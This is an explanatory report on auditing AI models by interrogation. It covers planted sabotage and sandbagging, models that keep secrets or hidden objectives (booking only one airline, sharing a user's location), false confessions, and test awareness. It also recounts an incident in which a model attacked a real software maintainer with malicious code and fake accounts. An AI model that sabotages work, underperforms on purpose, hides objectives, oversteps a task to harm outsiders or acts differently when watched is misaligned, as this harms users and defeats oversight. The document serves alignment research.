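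People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic later had investigator agents play it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas and had trouble keeping track of a long investigation. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

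Extra attempts could account for that improvement. If each agent has an independent 13 per cent chance, at least one of four will succeed 43 per cent of the time, though someone still has to pick out the right answer. A single agent that has settled on a wrong idea may also keep looking for evidence to support it, whereas a new one can start with a different idea. The agents depended heavily on tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data, so the result is only partly about questioning. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, which may have raised their scores.

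Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many transcripts that looked concerning, and a person had to review them.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from 700 scenarios. A human researcher who had these transcripts and two hours to reach a verdict classified all five models correctly, while the automated reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

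The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, and the summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged it. That evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of results, because all five models also showed a lot of erratic behaviour. Running more conversations therefore gave more chances to see the sabotage but also made it easier to miss among the other results. The test was easier than AuditBench in one respect, since nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide the sabotage.

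Long investigations can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The investigators had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were underperforming. They could read transcripts, prompt the models and study their activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. Calling every model harmless would have been correct for three of the five.

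The builders of the harmless models gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The underperforming models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. Prompting and reading transcripts had mostly worked in a simpler trial game, where the opposing team made only a token effort at deception.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the investigators got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored an underperforming model's full ability, but sometimes improved a harmless model too. Removing the problem was therefore easier than identifying which models had it. The exercise involved only one team and a few models, so its results can't be used to estimate a general error rate.

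### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

A model can also hide knowledge, using a fact in its answers while denying that it knows it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never said it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction. A third answered questions as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing.

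A smaller model then had to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was the user's gender, it had only two options. The table summarises what worked when the prompts were direct requests for the secret.

| Secret | Prefilling or user sampling | Reading activations | Many examples of confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |
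| Encoded instruction | Over 90% success | Some improvement | Mostly failed |
| User's gender | Over 90% success | Some improvement | Mostly failed |

In a typical prefilled reply, the tester wrote "My secret is:" and the model completed the sentence. This failed with the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. Asking for it in another language worked better. Which method worked therefore depended on how the model had learned to keep the secret, which a tester wouldn't normally know.

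The last column comes closest to testing the effect of length. The researchers filled a prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant revealed one secret after another, then asked the model for its real secret. The model did not follow the pattern. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the models may have been unable to take in enough examples, so a longer prompt or another model might give a different result.

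Each attempt to guess a secret used a single reply. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a capable person or model might have uncovered the secrets through ordinary multi-turn conversation. When the prompts were everyday requests, the hints sometimes revealed the word without any special method. The study therefore identifies useful ways to ask, but doesn't show that ordinary conversation would have failed.

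Prefilling can also produce misleading results. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. They also trained five control models without this behaviour. They collected 100 replies from each model with each of ten methods, which relied on prefilling or on giving the model another character. The bad behaviour appeared about equally often in both groups. Without the controls, a tester could have taken those replies as proof of a hidden behaviour.

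### Training a model to report on itself

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make the target model more honest before questioning it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects such as history or science. In half of them, the assistant gave a wrong answer and then admitted the mistake when asked. In the other half, it gave a right answer and confirmed it. None of the examples involved a secret objective.

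The researchers then gave the model tasks in which it had to pursue a hidden objective alongside the user's request. In one, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost much more. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. It had instructions to keep the objective confidential. The tasks took 20 to 150 turns, after which an interrogator asked about the objective.

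After the honesty training, a multiple-choice question about hidden objectives was enough to detect them. Li and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted and the share of its admissions that were true. Before the training, the score was 0 because the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards it averaged 0.98. When the model had no hidden objective, it claimed to have one at most 1 per cent of the time.

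The interrogator tried to recover the details with a four-question interview, one multiple-choice question followed by three open ones. The researchers divided each objective into three details and repeated the interview ten times. They counted a detail as recovered only if it appeared in at least half of the interviews. Before training, the interviews recovered none of the details. After training, they recovered between 28 and 100 per cent, depending on the task. The results stayed the same on three of the four tasks when the model also received an innocent objective to offer as a cover story.

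The order of the questions mattered. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice question and opened with a version of "What is your secret objective?", the model denied or refused more often. Li and colleagues suggest that an honest first answer makes later honest answers more likely, an effect that would be lost if each question were asked in a separate session. But the interview needed only four turns, and the same questions got nothing from the model before it was trained. An early false admission could likewise lead to further false details, so control sessions are important here too.

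The model's hidden objective was written in its instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. A goal learned in training would not be written anywhere in the conversation. AuditBench gives some reason to think that models can describe such behaviours, since many did so before they were trained not to. Li and colleagues did not test whether their method would bring those descriptions back. The method also requires permission to train the model, which an outside tester may not have, and it doesn't stop the model from pursuing the objective.

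### Planted behaviours and ones that arise by themselves

All these success rates measure how well interrogators find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into the model. A goal that developed by accident over months of training might be easier or harder to find.

A hidden behaviour might be harder to find in a real case than in these experiments, because short, narrow training leaves traces that a tester can detect. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an earlier version of their study. Their models had learned the secret from a small set of similar examples, which made it unrealistically easy to read from the activations. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training, the methods became less effective. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about AuditBench. They respond by testing tools on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows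 which way best resembles a future model with a real problem.

A behaviour that a model developed by itself might be easier to find than a planted one, because people who plant a behaviour can also train the model to conceal it. Taylor and colleagues point out that their underperforming models never had to reason about whether to do badly. A model that developed the habit by itself might write down its reasons, which a tester could read. But it might also adapt to the tester's methods, which would make it harder to catch. They defend their approach as a reasonable stand-in for what a malicious developer might do, or for a future model that could underperform without writing out its reasoning.

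The training can also affect an interrogation in ways unrelated to concealment. Wang and colleagues examined published models that had learned to answer only yes or no. When asked to explain a decision, one gave no explanation because training had damaged its ability to converse. Asking it more questions would reveal nothing, but this wouldn't show that a model that could still converse could keep the same secret.

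The investigator agent did better on Wang and colleagues' medical models when the model mentioned the bias in its step-by-step reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The effect of making a model more realistic varied: race-biased models that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, while gender-biased models that remained better at conversation revealed less. A tester therefore can't correct AuditBench's figures by simply raising or lowering them. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning as well as the planted behaviour, and moving its parameters partway back towards the original model's if training has done too much damage.

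A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. Kane and colleagues filtered the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen 3 14B, by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model, and then tested seven. The success rates above come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model. But a tester who uses the smaller versions should check them first, because an interrogator can't be blamed for missing a behaviour that is barely present.

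AuditBench models with the stricter training against confession also learned an unintended behaviour. In many conversations, they continued past the end of their own reply and invented the user's next message. They did this because about 11 per cent of the example pairs in their training data mistakenly contained a user's message in place of the assistant's. A scan of 11,060 investigation transcripts revealed the problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and repeated the experiments. The investigator agent would have received no credit for reporting the behaviour, because its instructions excluded formatting errors and the judge was checking for something else. A search for one planted behaviour can therefore overlook a real fault that is visible in the transcripts.

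Kane and colleagues also studied two behaviours that nobody had planted, which required different kinds of search. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent emotional distress, but only after several turns, so a test that sends one message would miss it. Qwen 3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. Ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this, and other researchers found it only by searching a very large number of prompts.

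Kane and colleagues' own method can detect either tendency without reproducing the circumstances that bring it out. They briefly train the model on examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small, random fraction of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up sooner than one that doesn't. Training 5 per cent of those parameters in Qwen raised false claims of running code to 64 per cent of the level reached by training all of them. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, for which the large search had found no prompts, did not appear at all. Gemma also showed distress with fewer trainable parameters than similar models needed. The tester still has to guess which behaviour to look for, and the researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

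## Checking that the questioning did not create what it found

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can check whether an interrogator has found it, but a tester who questions an ordinary model has no known answer to check against. If the booking assistant appears to admit on turn 40 that it favours Corvina, it may really favour Corvina, the judge may have misread the reply, or forty turns of accusation may have produced the admission.

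### How false alarms add up

If a single flag counts as exposure, a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent replies will flag 39 per cent of innocent fifty-turn sessions, but only about 5 per cent of five-turn ones. To keep the rate for fifty-turn sessions down to 5 per cent, the judge could wrongly flag only about one innocent reply in a thousand. Judges are rarely that accurate. SPINE's judge, for example, disagreed with a human annotator on 12 of 100 sampled turns.

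Requiring two flags instead of one would cut the 39 per cent to 9 per cent if the judge's errors were independent. The errors often aren't independent, because a judge that mistakes a model's dry humour for hostility on turn 12 will probably do so again on turn 30. The stricter rule would also miss a trait that shows only once.

The rarer the trait, the larger the share of flagged models that don't have it. Suppose 5 per cent of models have the trait, and the interrogation flags 80 per cent of those models and 20 per cent of the rest. (A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of turns will wrongly flag about 20 per cent of models after 22 turns.) Out of 1,000 models, the tester flags 40 with the trait and 190 without it, so only about one flagged model in six has it.

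Interrogating the 230 flagged models a second time would raise that share to nearly half, again if the errors were independent. But some models tend to give answers that look suspicious, and they would be flagged again.

### False confessions by people

People sometimes confess to crimes they did not commit. DNA testing cleared 250 convicted people in its first twenty-one years of use in the United States, and 40 of them had falsely confessed (Garrett, 2015, *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*).

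*The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) examines 125 false-confession cases. Where the length of the interrogation was known, it exceeded six hours in over 80 per cent of cases and twelve hours in half, and averaged 16.3 hours. Most routine interrogations take less than an hour, according to Criminal Legal News' *False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, and a standard police manual advises stopping after four hours except in unusual circumstances.

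These figures are weaker evidence about length than they appear. Reid's *Does an interrogation that exceeds 6 hours mean that the resulting confession* (2011) points out that only 44 of the 125 cases had a recorded length. Reid teaches interrogation techniques and so has a stake in the question, but the objection is fair. The figures also cover only false confessions, so they don't show how often long interrogations end in one. Innocent suspects may take longer to confess because they have nothing to admit, and police may question people longer about serious crimes. Long interrogations and false confessions clearly go together, but the figures can't show how much of the connection is causal.

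Suggestion is a separate danger. In *Substance of False Confessions*, Garrett (2010) describes one form, which he calls contamination, in which an interrogator lets slip a fact about the crime and the suspect repeats it. The confession then seems to contain something only the culprit could have known. Garrett recommends filming interrogations from beginning to end, which would let a court see who mentioned each fact first.

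Exhaustion can push a suspect to confess but has no effect on a chat model. Models also lack a protection that most innocent suspects have, the memory of what they were doing at the time. The booking assistant can't look back over its training to check whether anything taught it to prefer Corvina.

Suggestion carries over much better from people to models. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) compares models that change an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" to people who alter their memories to fit what others suggest. The question contains no evidence, but it implies that the user has a reason for doubt. The tester already has the complete record that Garrett wants from the police. If the transcript shows that the tester was the first to mention Corvina, the commission and the secret deal, the assistant's confession only agreed with what the tester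 had suggested.

### Models that admit to things they did not do

Cooney and colleagues asked models about hidden traits that nobody had trained them to have. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to four of the AuditBench behaviours, such as inventing citations or promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent.

Small wording changes altered Llama's answers. Among 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives, it answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective". It made four false admissions in all. Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that did have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. That version wrongly answered no to eight questions about the objective, but yes when asked if it secretly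 planned to take over the world.

On eleven questions about deliberately doing badly in tests, Llama 3.3 70B made three false admissions and a smaller Llama made six. Three models from Google and OpenAI made none. A tester therefore can't apply one model's false-alarm rate to another. AuditBench and the auditing game on deliberate underperformance both used Llama 3.3 70B, so when a model in those experiments admits to its planted behaviour, the admission may be partly due to Llama's readiness to admit things.

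Open questions have a similar effect. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed an unmodified Llama model to name its goal. It often made one up, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its developer.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models correctly reported that a user's suggestion had influenced an answer, which the researchers checked by comparing answers with and without the suggestion. GPT-5 mini acknowledged an influence in 71 per cent of the cases where there was one and 65 per cent of the cases where there wasn't. If the suggestion mattered half the time, only 52 per cent of GPT-5 mini's acknowledgements would be correct. GPT-5.5 was better at telling the two kinds of case apart, acknowledging an influence in 55 and 23 per cent of them respectively. The other nine models tended to miss real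 influences, acknowledging them in at most 31 per cent of cases.

Models will even accept responsibility for words they did not write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted answers that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, then asked the model whether the answers were its own. It disowned between 9 and 35 per cent of them, depending on the insertion method, though more detailed prompting raised this rate considerably.

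These experiments all used direct questions rather than long interrogations, so they give a starting rate of false admissions but don't show whether that rate rises over forty turns. Even if the rate doesn't rise, a longer interrogation gives the model more chances to make a false admission.

### Therapy-style interviews

*When AI Takes the Couch*, which first appeared in December 2025, describes therapy sessions that Khadangi and colleagues held with AI models. They told the models they would be "safe, supported and heard", asked open questions from a list for human therapists, and then gave them psychological questionnaires. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini responded with life stories in which their first training was a chaotic childhood, later training was punishment, and safety testing was betrayal. Gemini described "algorithmic scar tissue". Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

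The researchers claim to have found a stable set of recurring themes in these models, including training, evaluation, constraint, shame and replacement. They call this pattern an alignment conflict schema. They don't claim that the models are conscious or suffer.

The July 2026 version of the study kept the questions the same but varied the interviewer's manner. Each session ended with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates moderate or severe anxiety.

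| Interviewer's manner | Average anxiety score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Businesslike, declining to engage with feelings | 0 | 0% |

A tester would have reported anxious models after using only the warm interviewer and calm models after using only the neutral one, so the questionnaire did not measure a level of anxiety that the models had before the interview began.

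The obvious objection is that the models were playing the role they were given. Their training text includes many therapy blogs and trauma memoirs, and a model asked about its "early years" can easily describe its developers as strict parents. Khadangi and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why the models chose the same few themes from all the stories a therapy client might tell. The themes also appeared in fresh sessions and in a performance review with no therapist. When the researchers banned technical words such as "training" and "datasets", those words nearly disappeared, but shame still appeared in 44 per cent of answers, about as often as before.

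The reply succeeds for some themes but not others. Developers do train, test and restrict these models, so a model that talks about itself is likely to mention these facts in any setting, including a performance review. Shame and anxiety are the themes that would suggest something hidden, but they depended heavily on the setting. When the researchers told the models to describe themselves in the third person and without emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while the total number of themes hardly changed. Khadangi and colleagues also rate how well role-play fits each of their ten tests, and they rate none as inconsistent with it.

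Other evidence suggests that models readily invent a past when a user invites them to share one. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), a simulated user described a personal experience and asked the model to respond in kind. The model made up an experience of its own, such as volunteering on a crisis line, on about 40 per cent of turns. It still did so on 22 per cent of turns with a plain assistant prompt. Telling the model that it had no past reduced the rate to 1 per cent, but an unrelated instruction did not have this effect.

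A tester can use the same kind of instruction as a check. If adding a one-sentence instruction removes a confession, the confession probably came from the role rather than from training. The check isn't conclusive, because an instruction could also lead a model to conceal something true. Correcting the story later may be less effective. Khadangi and colleagues contradicted the models' emotional accounts halfway through some sessions and found no detectable reduction in the themes of those accounts, although the correction itself mentioned punishment and training.

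### What a model says and what it does

False confessions make a harmless model look guilty. An interview can also clear a model that would do harm, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it investigated an incident in its own testing.

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world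 harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief caused the attack by going back to the moment before the model submitted the code. They summarized the session so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

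Once the researchers had added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when allowed to carry on, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. It usually stopped only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

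An interview alone would have cleared Mythos 5. A longer one might have been even more misleading, since the model's answers became more reassuring as the evidence accumulated while its behaviour stayed the same. The model may not have been lying. Across the models, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people. A direct question about harm makes a model consider something it may never consider while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have enough information about the training to test this.

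The model's explanations were unreliable too. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave this answer more often the longer it had worked on the task, without new evidence. A tester who asked the same question early and late in that session would have seen a change that the session itself produced.

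These experiments covered only security exercises, so the gap may be smaller in other kinds of work.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. To see how often models suspect one, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted a suspicion that hadn't affected its behaviour, so a tester shouldn't treat the higher figure as the share of runs in which the model suspected a test during the exercise.

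Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for the later Claude Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. The later Claude models were also much more likely to recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at noticing when someone is checking.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent. It might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

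Psychological questionnaires are easy to recognise, and a model's answers can depend heavily on how a tester presents the questions. Khadangi and colleagues gave models the questions either one at a time or all at once. On a worry scale that runs from 16 to 80, one version of ChatGPT scored 80 when the questions came one at a time and 16 when they came together. Its score on an anxiety test fell from 12 to 0. When given the whole questionnaire, ChatGPT often named it, so it may have been giving the answers of a healthy person. Gemini 3.0 Pro's anxiety score instead rose from 15 to 19.

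Recognizing a test does not by itself determine a model's score. In the experiment with four interviewers, the models could name the anxiety test in all 100 sessions, but their scores still varied with the interviewer's manner.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of length, so it is unclear whether the fortieth question arouses more suspicion than the first. A tester can measure this by copying the session at several points and asking each copy what the conversation is for.

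### Six checks

Each of the following checks catches a different error. A tester who can't run all of them should at least report which ones they skipped.

1. **Question a control model in the same way.** This catches judges that flag innocent replies and models that admit to anything. For a commercial product, the tester may have no version known to be free of the trait. A control question is a partial substitute. The tester can accuse the booking assistant of favouring a hotel chain that doesn't exist. If it confesses to that as readily as it confesses to favouring Corvina, neither confession is worth much.

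2. **Use a neutral interrogator.** This catches suggestion. The interrogator should not know which trait the tester suspects, should keep the same manner throughout, and should let the model be the first to mention any incriminating detail. If only a warm or accusing interrogator gets the result, the tester should report it as a response to that kind of questioning.

3. **Repeat the questions in fresh sessions.** This catches results that came from chance or from the earlier conversation. It doesn't catch a leading question, which has the same wording in every session, or a model that makes the same false admission every time. Those errors need the first two checks.

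4. **Fix the rule for exposure beforehand.** This catches the temptation to read fifty replies, pick the strangest and decide afterwards that it was what one was looking for. The tester should write down the rule, the number of turns and the number of flags required before running any sessions. The rule also needs a trial on sample replies. Prasanna and colleagues found their automated grader too strict about one planted behaviour and too lenient about another.

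5. **Don't tell the judges which model they are reading.** This catches judges who see what they expect to see. Khadangi and colleagues hid the experimental condition from whoever coded the answers, although an answer addressed to a therapist can give the condition away. It helps to mix in transcripts from control models and to let the judge find nothing. Prasanna and colleagues did the latter. They gave a second model a few answers, without a list of possible traits, and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none.

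6. **Compare the answers with behaviour outside the interview.** This catches false confessions and false reassurance alike. The tester gives the booking assistant several hundred ordinary requests, in which nobody mentions Corvina or bias, and counts how often it recommends the chain over a better hotel. If it has confessed but its recommendations are fair, the confession was probably induced. If it has denied any preference but keeps choosing Corvina, the recommendations are the better evidence. The requests have to look like real ones, because a model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better than usual.
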